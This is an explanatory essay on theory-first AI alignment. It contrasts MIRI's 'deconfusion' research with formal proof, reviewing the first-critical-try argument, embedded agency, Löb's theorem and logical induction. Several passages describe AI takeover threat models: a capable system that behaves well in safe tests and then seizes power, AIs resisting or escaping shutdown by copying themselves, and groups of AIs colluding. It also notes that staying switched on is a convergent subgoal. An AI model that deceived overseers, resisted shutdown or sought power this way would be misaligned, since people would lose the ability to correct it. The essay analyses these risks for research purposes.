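# Deconfusion and formal proof: two meanings of theory-first AI alignment

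## Why would anyone ask for theory before building advanced AI?

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Most alignment work proceeds by trial and error, as most engineering does. Researchers train a system, look for bad behaviour, change something and try again. Theory-first alignment is the view that trial and error will not be enough for the most capable systems, and that researchers must develop the theory needed to align advanced AI before anyone builds or deploys it.

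The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long argued for a version of this view. MIRI (2018) said it aimed to clear up enough basic confusion about alignment and intelligence for people to think clearly about the risks before the technology could cause a catastrophe.

Some people who want theory before building advanced AI want clear concepts of what an AI system is doing when it pursues a goal, and others want mathematical proof that a given system is safe. Both groups usually start from the same worry about failure.

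### Learning from failure

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if this process works for alignment, humanity probably survives, because people are good at fixing problems they can see. On this view, humanity dies mostly in worlds where the process fails, so Wentworth wants research to concentrate on those worlds. The argument is about where to spend effort and doesn't establish how likely such worlds are.

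The loop can still work after some very bad surprises. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15; the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. The designers survived and could work out what they had got wrong.

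With some AI failures, perhaps nobody would be. The first critical try is the first time an AI able to cause an irreversible catastrophe runs in conditions where it could do so. The standard statement of the worry is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky published in June 2022 under the full title *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI with the whole range of human mental abilities). In plain steps, the reasoning goes like this:

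1. Developers learn how AI systems behave largely by running them and correcting what goes wrong.
2. Past some level of capability, a system with the wrong aims could kill everyone, or take control for good.
3. Below that level people survive their mistakes and learn from them. Past it, the worst mistakes leave nobody to do the learning.
4. So the knowledge that keeps the first such system safe has to exist already, and nobody can have got it by watching such a system fail.

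Yudkowsky argues that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system could take such drastic action without malice if its goal left people out. His examples of dangerous capability include an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks.

Yudkowsky places nearly all of the danger in the lack of a second attempt. Given unlimited retries, he writes, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. He says he is not asking for "provable" alignment, and he would accept a powerful and useful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. In December 2025, Jakub Kraus reviewed for Lawfare the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Kraus noted that the two were worried about a superintelligence, a system smarter than humanity put together, and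 not about any AI system then in existence.

### Why test results might not carry over

Developers can test weaker systems first, but much of the argument is about how far those tests would help. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, addresses this question using the example of space probes, which engineers cannot retrieve for repair.

NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, gathered in the feed lines during the eleven-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers could learn from earlier probes and test parts in vacuum chambers, and they knew the relevant physics very well, but they could not reproduce eleven months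 of weightlessness on the ground.

The designers of the Viking 1 lander planned for mistakes by building it to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982, engineers sent an update meant to look after the ageing battery, but it overwrote the lander's antenna-pointing software. The lander could then receive no further updates, so nobody could undo the mistake. An off-switch on an AI system is also meant for correcting mistakes, and it could fail in the same way. If the fault is in the off-switch itself, the operators again have only one chance to get the system right.

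These were single tries for the people running the missions and not for humanity, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. NASA went on to launch other probes.

AI poses a further difficulty that space probes do not. In a safe test, the AI could not take over even if it tried, and a capable system may be able to tell. Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A patient thief would return the ten dollars. Repeating the test does not solve the problem, because the AI still could not take over in any repetition, whereas in the dangerous situation it could.

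The analogies show that careful people with good science can still fail on a first attempt. But they don't establish a failure rate for AI, and many probes have worked.

### From one try to theory

If trial and error cannot supply all the knowledge developers need, the rest has to come from somewhere else. A commenter in a 2026 forum discussion argued that developers depend on theory because they have only one shot. They can make AI more capable by trying many things and keeping what works, with little idea why it works, but safety requires something that works every time, including in a situation nobody has been in yet.

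Theory helps with that situation because explaining why a method works gives some grounds for predicting when it will fail. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with metallurgists before the twentieth century, who mixed alloys, heated and cooled them, and wrote down the recipes that worked. They could not predict an alloy's crystal structure in advance. Such recipes are useful for alloys already made but a poor guide to new ones. Yudkowsky thinks the makers of current AI are in a similar position, or a worse one.

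Having only one critical try is a weaker argument for theory than it may look, though. The Mars Observer's engineers had excellent theory and still lost the probe. Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people should learn nothing from earlier AIs and work everything out from first principles, which he says misrepresents his position. Theory-first alignment is a claim about what people must know by the time of the first critical try, and experiments on weaker systems may be part of how they learn it.

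Yudkowsky accepts the whole argument and concludes that nobody should build superintelligence at all. He says the first skill of a good engineer in an unforgiving field is recognising which projects are beyond anyone's present understanding, and he counts superintelligence among them.

### What the critics dispute

Few careful critics deny that a catastrophe could be irreversible. They dispute how much follows from it.

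The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that many ordinary acts are critical tries in some sense. If a bottle of water contained a deadly poison, for example, anyone who drank from it would not get to learn from the mistake. People rarely worry about this because poison is so unlikely. Having only one try is frightening only if there is also a fair chance of failure, which has to be argued separately.

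Carlsmith adds that people do sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon after practising in safer settings that were close enough to the real one for the lessons to hold. People may also catch an AI in a failed attempt to seize power, and learn from that. On this account, the debate should be about whether AI offers safer settings that are close enough, which is a separate question from whether there is a first critical try.

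There might never be a "first critical try", at least in the usual sense. Carlsmith ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. If power stays spread widely enough and defences keep improving, no single AI need ever have that ability, and he thinks people should work to keep it that way. But he worries that holding one very capable AI in check may require other very capable AIs, and that the whole group might be able to take over together even if no member could alone. He thinks that situation is much harder to avoid.

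He also argues that passing the first critical try does not end the danger, since more capable systems may follow, and each of them has to go right too. If every try carries the same independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one percent per try, the chance of surviving a hundred tries is about 37 percent. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay added that the risk has to keep falling from one try to the next, and that a fall in proportion to 1/*n* is too slow, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

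The same comment thread contains the most useful exchange on how much people can learn beforehand. One participant quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had answered *AGI Ruin* in 2022. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often slides between two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the issue had always been whether people would learn *enough*. Another commenter observed that the remaining disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to dangerous ones, and that the essay does not establish how much does. That seems right, and the examples of the Mars Observer and the Moon landing do not establish it either.

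### Two things "theory" can mean

Someone who accepts the premise and wants the theory still has to decide exactly what to ask for. One property that sounds simple is that an AI does not resist being switched off.

Some people ask for theory because they want to know what it means to switch an AI off, or for an AI to resist being switched off. The answer is easy for a desk lamp, but a computer program can copy itself to another machine, and then it is unclear whether stopping the original counts as switching the system off. A program that talks to its operators might also persuade them, with good arguments, to leave it running. If honest persuasion isn't resistance, perhaps flattery is, and somebody has to say what counts as resistance and why.

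Anyone who asks this question will soon be asking about agents in general, meaning systems that choose their actions according to what they expect those actions to bring about. This definition is less precise than it sounds, because real agents have no sharp boundary with the world around them. MIRI has studied agents that are part of the world they act on, are smaller than that world and have to reason about themselves.

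MIRI calls the work of making such questions thinkable "deconfusion", and holds that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". According to *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's researchers looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts being shut down but does not try to cause the shutdown, and they never found one.

Another reader, faced with the same property, wants to see it proved. That request needs three ingredients.

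- **Specification.** A specification is the formal statement of the property that a system is supposed to have. For the off-switch it might be that, once the stop signal arrives, the program carries out no further instructions on that computer.
- **System model.** A system model is a mathematical description of the system, and of its surroundings where they matter. Any proof is about this description, and applies to the physical machine only so far as the description fits it.
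- **Proof.** A proof is a series of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, that leads from stated assumptions to a conclusion. In this case the conclusion is that the system model satisfies the specification in every case the assumptions cover.

If people write the proof out formally enough, a small program can check every step, which makes it a machine-checkable proof.

Proofs appeal to somebody who has only one try because they can cover cases that nobody has tested. The forum post *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* makes this connection when it complains that software hardly ever works on its first test, and that machine learning makes matters worse because it is poorly suited to formal verification, the practice of producing such proofs about computer systems.

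The specification in the list mentions only one computer. The first reader would notice this straight away and ask about the copies on other machines. The second reader could reply that even a careful definition of "switched off" does not show that any actual system meets it.

Formal proof has received public funding as well as support from enthusiasts. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, has paid for work on mathematical assurances for AI through its Safeguarded AI programme.

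## What is deconfusion?

In a 2018 post for MIRI, Nate Soares described deconfusion as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". This requires concepts that stay coherent when someone reasons with them, but not a solution to any problem.

Soares's first example is infinity. At the age of ten, he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave eight equal to zero. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused. By twenty he had resolved the puzzle because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since developed, not because he was a better mathematician than his predecessors.

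Cantor treated two collections as the same size if their members can be paired one to one with none left over. Adding eight items to the front of the list 1, 2, 3, … doesn't change its size, because each old item can move down eight places and the longer list still pairs off with the original. "Subtract infinity" led to nonsense because it doesn't name a single operation. Removing every number above 8 from the original list leaves eight numbers, but removing every even number leaves infinitely many.

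The physicist Michael Faraday had a different problem. His intuition guided him to discover a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects, but he could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read that work and invented a language that expressed it, by Soares's count, in three lines. Faraday was mostly right, but others could not easily build on what he knew. Soares therefore also uses "deconfusion" to mean turning one person's good intuition into something others can use and correct.

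Soares also recalls conversations about AI risk in 1998, which he says made no progress. Serious people, some of them now his colleagues, suggested that intelligence was an incoherent concept, or that the economy was already superintelligent. Others said that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would be clever enough to see that it shouldn't, or that people could just unplug it. Today, Soares says, a 14-year-old can skip those arguments by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This example is weaker than the other two. Anyone who accepts Cantor's definitions can check that they resolve the puzzle about infinity, whereas a change in what people say about AI could reflect greater clarity or just a change of opinion.

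### Why "optimisation" and "aiming" are still confused

Soares expects advanced AI to exert enormous force on the world, and he thinks that the greater the force, the more precisely people need to direct it. He doubts that the present concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" are precise enough for this, partly because he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense if someone pushed him to explain either word.

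Soares illustrates the difficulty with evolution. Natural selection favoured genomes that left more copies of themselves, and it produced human brains, which have aims of their own. People play video games, eat ice cream and use birth control, which works directly against the criterion that shaped them. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Soares worries that this too could produce a system whose aims differ from the target used in training. Natural selection also produced human brains without any understanding of them, and he concludes that people could reach general intelligence by trial and error while still confused about how to direct it.

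A commenter on the forum page for *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) suggested that MIRI was creating problems for itself by using "optimisation" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. The commenter pointed out that the algorithms for the two are often quite different. This distinction is a small, useful piece of deconfusion, but it does not resolve Soares's worry. He wants to know when a search for good values of a function will produce an agent with preferences, and what that agent will prefer.

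"Aiming" at something in the real world is no easier to define. Soares sees no need to worry about Deep Blue or AlphaGo taking over the world, however much computing power they had, because Deep Blue reasoned only about chess and AlphaGo only about Go. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to start when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't require correct physics, since ancient people reasoned about the world without any. It may require a representation of the whole of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard doesn't. Soares suspects that these questions are themselves muddled.

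Soares does not think that answering them would directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system. The purpose is to give future developers "an unobstructed view of the problem". One comparison he makes is with interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers off, and the errors can build up unseen. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through each step, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make programs faster, and somebody had to think carefully about rounding before anyone could write a program that uses it. Soares thinks it plausible that clear concepts of alignment would help in a similar way, by making an aligned system possible without changing the available routes to a powerful one.

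### Aiming at the Moon without Newton

Yudkowsky tried to convey what this sort of research is like in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. It takes place in a world where people fly aircraft and talk about going to the Moon but don't have Newton's laws or calculus. The dialogue is between Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, and Alfonso, who doubts that her work is useful.

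Alfonso would point the rocket's nose at the Moon and let the pilot correct the course on the way. Beth replies that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky. The right path may not be straight, and may not involve pointing at the Moon. She also suspects that steering fins stop working at great heights, so a crew on a badly wrong course could not turn round as they could in an aeroplane.

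Beth's institute studies how fast an ideal cannon would have to fire, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, for the ball to keep circling the planet and passing through its starting point. Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a real spacecraft out of a cannon, and Beth agrees. She chose the problem because anyone who knew how to land on the Moon would find it easy, so it alarms her that nobody can solve it.

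A physics student in our world can solve this problem in one line. A ball moving at speed *v* around a circle of radius *R* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*R*. Gravity has to supply that acceleration, *g*, so *v* = √(*gR*), or about 7.9 kilometres per second near the Earth's surface. Launching a rocket takes more than this formula, but people can derive it only once they see that a body in orbit is falling all the time, and without that idea they have little hope of plotting a course to the Moon.

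Alfonso then accuses Beth of wanting mathematical certainty about spacecraft, and she denies it. Even a theorem about a rocket's path in a perfect vacuum would not make her sure where a real rocket would end up. She hopes to get from roughly no chance of success to some chance, not from 99 percent to 100. She wants Alfonso to sketch how a simplified version of his rocket would move, in enough detail that he can't say he meant something else each time somebody finds a fault. Mathematics is useful to her largely because it lets other people show that an idea is wrong.

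The dialogue explains MIRI's outlook well but is little help in deciding whether that outlook is correct. Readers already know that orbits and calculus were the right things to study, while Beth doesn't and admits that the cannonball may turn out not to matter. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a reply to Yudkowsky, adds that Newtonian mechanics would have been useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, because people had many other problems to solve.

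### Agents inside their own world

MIRI's closest equivalent to Beth's cannonball is its work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of their own world. MIRI released the first version of its main survey of the subject, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), in 2018. The survey introduces the subject through two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function that turns his sequences of button presses into pictures on a screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. Theorists understand agents like Alexei fairly well. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of such an agent, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it makes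 clear what such an agent is doing.

Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her own choice is a fact about that world. Her mind is smaller than the world, she can alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. There is no model of Emmy comparable to AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four areas and stress that these overlap heavily.

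Decision theory is about how an agent like Emmy can compare her options. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about money. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays better. If the search finds a proof, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. With enough time to search, the agent takes the $5, even though the program looks safe. To see why, let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

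1. Suppose that a proof of *P* exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of *P* is then true. The second half is true as well, because logicians count any "if" statement as true when its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the agent can prove this much.
4. According to a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true can also prove *P*. The proof therefore exists, and the agent takes the $5.

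The puzzle interests Demski and Garrabrant because it shows that nobody has properly worked out what it means to consider an action one is not going to take, even though people do this all the time without trouble. They are not worried that real machines will make mistakes with banknotes.

A second area, embedded world-models, concerns beliefs that are part of the world they describe. Suppose a surveyor must map the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will read the map and then choose a different route. No map can be accurate. Two players of rock-paper-scissors face the same problem if each can predict the other. Standard probability theory offers limited help, because many of its guarantees require the true state of the world to be on the agent's list of possibilities from the start.

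Robust delegation is about handing a task to something more capable than oneself. For example, a visitor to a new city plans her route but not every step, and trusts her future self with the rest. It is hard to explain how an agent could justify trusting a later, smarter version of itself. If it does so because it trusts the output of its own reasoning, it becomes inconsistent, for reasons related to Löb's theorem. An agent that trusts its later selves for no reason can put a task off forever, because it can always leave the task for the next day. Researchers have found ways to avoid both problems only for limited kinds of agents.

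The remaining area, subsystem alignment, deals with conflicts inside an agent. Suppose we search a huge range of programs for one that makes good pizza. We may find a program that enjoys kneading dough and chopping ingredients, because those activities led to pizza in every case tested. In new circumstances they might not, and a capable program could notice the difference and exploit it. Soares makes the same point about evolution.

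MIRI graded its own progress in these areas from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), it gave work on world-models a 5 for both 2015 and 2016 and a 2 for 2017, while decision theory got a 3 every year. The papers listed as introductions to world-models include one from 2016 on logical induction, and Soares also picks out that paper as an example of successful deconfusion.

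### How likely is an unproved theorem?

Mathematicians often feel a conjecture is probably true. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, many people might have become a little more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) admit they were tempted to. How much more confident should anyone have been?

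Probability theory was no help, as one example shows. Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π would naturally give a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that it is a 7. By the laws of probability, however, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* must be at least as probable as *A*. If the claim about π is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because any statement implies a truth of mathematics. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same reasoning puts its probability at zero, so the laws rule out 10 percent in either case.

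Probability theory treats everyone as already knowing every consequence of what they believe. This is harmless for a hidden coin, because thinking can't reveal how it landed. It is a problem for a digit of π, which a person can work out by thinking alone and is uncertain about only for lack of time. I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. Later writers proposed ignoring the rule about implication until someone proves the implication, but that left open which probabilities to use in the meantime.

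### Prices that nobody can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents on day *n* means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of one half that day and will buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, and by day *n* it has proved a finite set of them.

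Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had long before used a similar idea to defend ordinary probability theory. They argued that a rational person's betting odds should never let a bookmaker win money for certain. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can always win. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea but limit the bookmaker.

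In their version, traders look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. On any given day, a trader's cash and shares have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that is logically consistent with the theorems established so far. The trader exploits the market if all these values, over all days, are bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Any sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

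Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The proof arrives on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which is the most it could ever lose, because from day 10 onwards each share is certainly worth a dollar. On day 100 the trader has 100 shares that cost $50 and are worth $100, and on day 1,000 the profit is $500. These prices fail the test because the trader can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. A permanent price of 99 cents would fail too, because a profit of a cent a day also adds up without limit, so the price has to rise towards a dollar.

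Traders can even profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Sometimes neither of two sentences is provable, but there is a proof that at least one of them is true. Ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents cost $5. Once that proof comes out, the shares must together be worth at least $10. A trader who can keep repeating the purchase exploits the market without knowing which sentence is true.

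The researchers proved that for any such process of generating theorems, a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. Roughly, the program combines more and more traders into one big trader, and each day looks for prices at which the big trader has almost nothing to gain. It can always find them because the rules require a trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. For the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents", a trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other would leave no stable price. If the trader's orders change smoothly, there must be a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

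Garrabrant and colleagues derived many results from this one criterion. The price of each sentence approaches a fixed value, and these final prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows. The prices can also reflect a pattern that nobody has proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For each new input, a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to the output being one of those three, possibly long before anyone could finish running the program. The researchers had listed 17 properties that a good method should have. Their method has 12 of them, though they designed it to have only two. They took this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning about mathematics is.

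### What stayed unclear

The properties the method lacks also matter. No method could have all 17, because some are incompatible, but others are missing because of this method's own limits. It is far too slow for practical use, and it cannot choose what to think about, so nobody can ask it to concentrate on a particular conjecture. Most of its good behaviour is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Its prices might still be badly wrong on any particular day, which is a problem for somebody who has only one critical try.

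Logical induction also does not settle the puzzle of the two banknotes. To compare its options, an agent that will certainly take the $10 has to ask what would happen if it took the $5, which means reasoning sensibly about something it could prove false. Mathematicians do this when they ask what would follow if a theorem were untrue. Garrabrant and colleagues had some hope that logical inductors would do it well, but could not prove that they do. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short version of the paper, still calls logical induction only a "partial solution".

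Soares also has a modest view of the achievement. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, even in principle. He was excited that they now could, rather than by any particular theorem or algorithm.

Logical induction therefore blurs the distinction between deconfusion and proof. The paper contains many proofs, and it has close counterparts to a specification and a system model. But the specification is only that no efficient trader can exploit the prices. The system takes no actions in the world, and the model includes no people for it to help or harm. An AI could make good use of a logical inductor whether its aims were terrible or excellent. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that such theory would eventually help engineers design reliable systems by letting them compare practical shortcuts with an ideal method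 known to behave well. But their theorems are about reasoning well, and none implies that any AI is safe.

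## How could anyone tell that a confusion had been removed?

A small program can check a formal proof and accept or reject it, but nobody has such a program for concepts. Soares conceded in 2018 that, for the time being, people had to judge MIRI's deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. He also knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report that they had become a little less confused about something. Part of the trouble, he thought, is that the new idea usually sounds obvious once stated.

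Without a checker, people have to go by indirect signs, and all of them can mislead.

### Signs that a concept is sound

The disappearance of a paradox is good evidence that a confusion has been removed only if people can then answer questions they couldn't answer before. A paradox can also disappear because people stop asking about it. A teacher could end the ten-year-old's puzzle about eight plus infinity by banning the word "infinity" from the classroom. Cantor's definitions, by contrast, let people settle new questions, such as whether there are more fractions than whole numbers (there aren't).

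A mathematical definition can also leave the original confusion in place, even if every theorem about it is correct. Adam Shimi (2021), in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, describes rushing to write down a formula, studying it, and forgetting the idea it was meant to capture. Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, admits doing this with "goal-directedness", roughly the degree to which a system acts in pursuit of a goal.

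Soares gives more weight to whether an idea passes accurately from one person to another. Archimedes could do useful work in calculus, but thousands of years passed before people could simply teach it. This test excludes insights that only one person can use, but shared mistakes can still pass it, since two astrologers with the same training can draw up the same horoscope. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar complaint about the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, whose graphs and equations attracted many imitators. Its author enjoyed working through that notation as a student, but now thinks that theories stacked on other theories in this way predict very little.

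A good idea can also fail this test because somebody explained it badly. Soares says his own academic papers did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about, and that their readers often badly misunderstood his motives. In 2018 MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private by default, partly from worry that they might help others build more capable AI. Outsiders could hardly show that they had understood ideas they never received, and MIRI expected to get less feedback from outside researchers.

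Agreement between people who worked separately is better evidence. The classic example comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to know exactly what it means to work something out by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church defined this using a system for rewriting formulas, and Alan Turing defined it using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of instructions. The two definitions look very different but identify exactly the same functions as computable.

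Mathematicians have proved that Church's and Turing's definitions of computability are equivalent, but they can't prove that either one captures what people had always meant by "following rules", because that older notion was never formal. People accept that the definitions capture it because many other definitions also turned out to be equivalent and nobody has found a convincing counterexample. This may be the best precedent for judging deconfusion when there is no proof to check. But agreement is much weaker evidence when it comes from people who trained together and read the same forum, since they may only share an assumption.

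Correct predictions can also give researchers reason to trust a concept. *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, a companion to Shimi's post, gives an example. A system that is hardly goal-directed should not have convergent subgoals, which are subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or staying switched on. So if a definition gives a low score to a system that works hard to stay switched on, the definition is wrong. Researchers can test a definition this way on existing systems, though a pass would not show that it works for much more capable ones. And if the definition is vague enough, somebody can always reinterpret it to fit the result.

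Finally, developers might build something differently because of the concept, as programmers do when they use interval arithmetic. This is closest to what theory-first researchers ultimately want. But people adopt ideas because they are convenient or fashionable, and they may ignore a correct idea that is impractical to use. Soares pointed out that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, and said they weren't supposed to. This evidence may also come too late for anyone worried about the first critical try.

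### What was the research supposed to achieve?

Which of these signs matters most depends on what the research is for, and its supporters and critics disagreed about that for years. In a 2020 forum post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Issa Rice complained that it was "not even clear what the disagreement is about". HRAD, or "highly reliable agent designs", is a name for MIRI's theoretical programme, including its work on embedded agency. The post grew into a paper by Rice and Manheim (2022), *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, which distinguishes four arguments, or "cases", for the programme.

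- **Incidental utility.** The research produces something useful for safety, whether or not other research would produce more. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions could fail.
- **Deconfusion.** Nobody can hope to align advanced AI while so confused about agency. On this view the research need not end in a precise theory, or in any final theory, so long as people become much less confused.
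- **Precise specification.** The research will lead to a theory so exact that people can build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Demski has said he expects this to become possible.
- **Prediction.** The research will lead to a theory that takes any agent at all, including one that nobody designed to be understandable, and says roughly what it will do.

To distinguish precise specification from prediction, Rice and Manheim let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how the AI system *x* will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes *P*(*x*) true for at least one advanced system, which developers could then choose to build. Prediction is much more demanding because it requires *P*(*x*) to be true for every system, including any that a less careful company trains. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the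 case for prediction, although some critics seemed to be arguing against it. John Wentworth, who did not work at MIRI, had said that prediction was his aim.

All four cases have critics. Dai himself gave up decision theory, partly because he feared it would advance AI capabilities faster than safety. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against the case for deconfusion, saying that other kinds of research, including work on machine learning, also clear up confusions. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought an imprecise theory would be too many steps away from a real system to help align it. He also expected MIRI's theories to stay imprecise, which is an objection to the case for precise specification too. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that even an exact theory would be usable, because AIXI is exact but engineers don't seem to have been able to apply it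 to real systems.

Shah's objection relies on a disputed distinction between precise and imprecise theories. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it, and imprecise if they can build at most one. Yet in a comment under Rice's 2020 post, Manheim had said he disagreed with a key part of this distinction.

Rice and Manheim don't decide who is right, but they write that "the specific way in which HRAD helps with alignment has been vague". They also found that supporters sometimes used more than one case for the research, or left it unclear which they meant. This makes it hard to agree on whether a result is a success, even for people who agree on the facts. For example, logical induction did well by the standard of the deconfusion case but has achieved very little by that of the prediction case, because nobody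 can use it to forecast what a given AI will do.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, gives a different explanation of why outsiders find such work hard to judge. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research, motivated by alignment, on what agents, goals and reasoning are. Altair, who works in the field, thinks people apply the wrong standards to it. Scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, then check its predictions. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that don't have to describe anything real. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, but almost entirely through mathematics, and without yet knowing which mathematical objects are the right ones.

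Being asked what experiments he plans to run feels to Altair like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He gives two main reasons for not running any. First, powerful agents don't exist yet, and he expects them to be deadly by default, so building one to study it wouldn't be worth the risk. He said in August 2025 that existing models didn't display the phenomenon he was trying to understand, a judgement that gets harder to defend as AI systems do more on their own. Second, he doesn't think he is short of data. A chemist could never have learned from everyday experience which theory of matter was true, but Altair believes he has learned enough about agents from a few decades of living among people. In his words, "we're lacking understanding of the information we already have".

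Altair's model is the theory of computation. A computation is the same whether it is done by a person with a pencil or a machine with transistors, so once people had a good definition, they could make progress without checking their work against any device. Altair doubts that Archimedes could have found the theory, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before Turing, could have worked it out if they had badly needed to. He also doubts that Turing overcame any difficulty in his 1936 paper by running an experiment. People also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers.

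Altair says Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters under the essay, gjm and dsj, questioned this. As dsj remembered from Andrew Hodges's biography, Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics set by David Hilbert, which was to find a method for deciding whether any given statement of logic is provable. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version.

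Hilbert's problem existed before Turing's definition, and other people cared about the answer. When Turing used his imaginary machines to show that the method Hilbert wanted does not exist, those people could see that the definition had helped answer the question. Agent foundations also has many puzzles, such as the one about the two banknotes, but most of them come from the same people who propose the solutions.

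### What the commenters said

The longest reply to Altair came from an anonymous commenter who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety. The commenter thought the comparison with Turing assumed what Altair needed to show. Computation turned out to have a short, exact definition that everybody could agree on, but it may be unusual. People have intuitions about many other things that nobody has formalised nearly so well. How would anyone know, before having a theory of agency, whether agency is like computation or like these other things?

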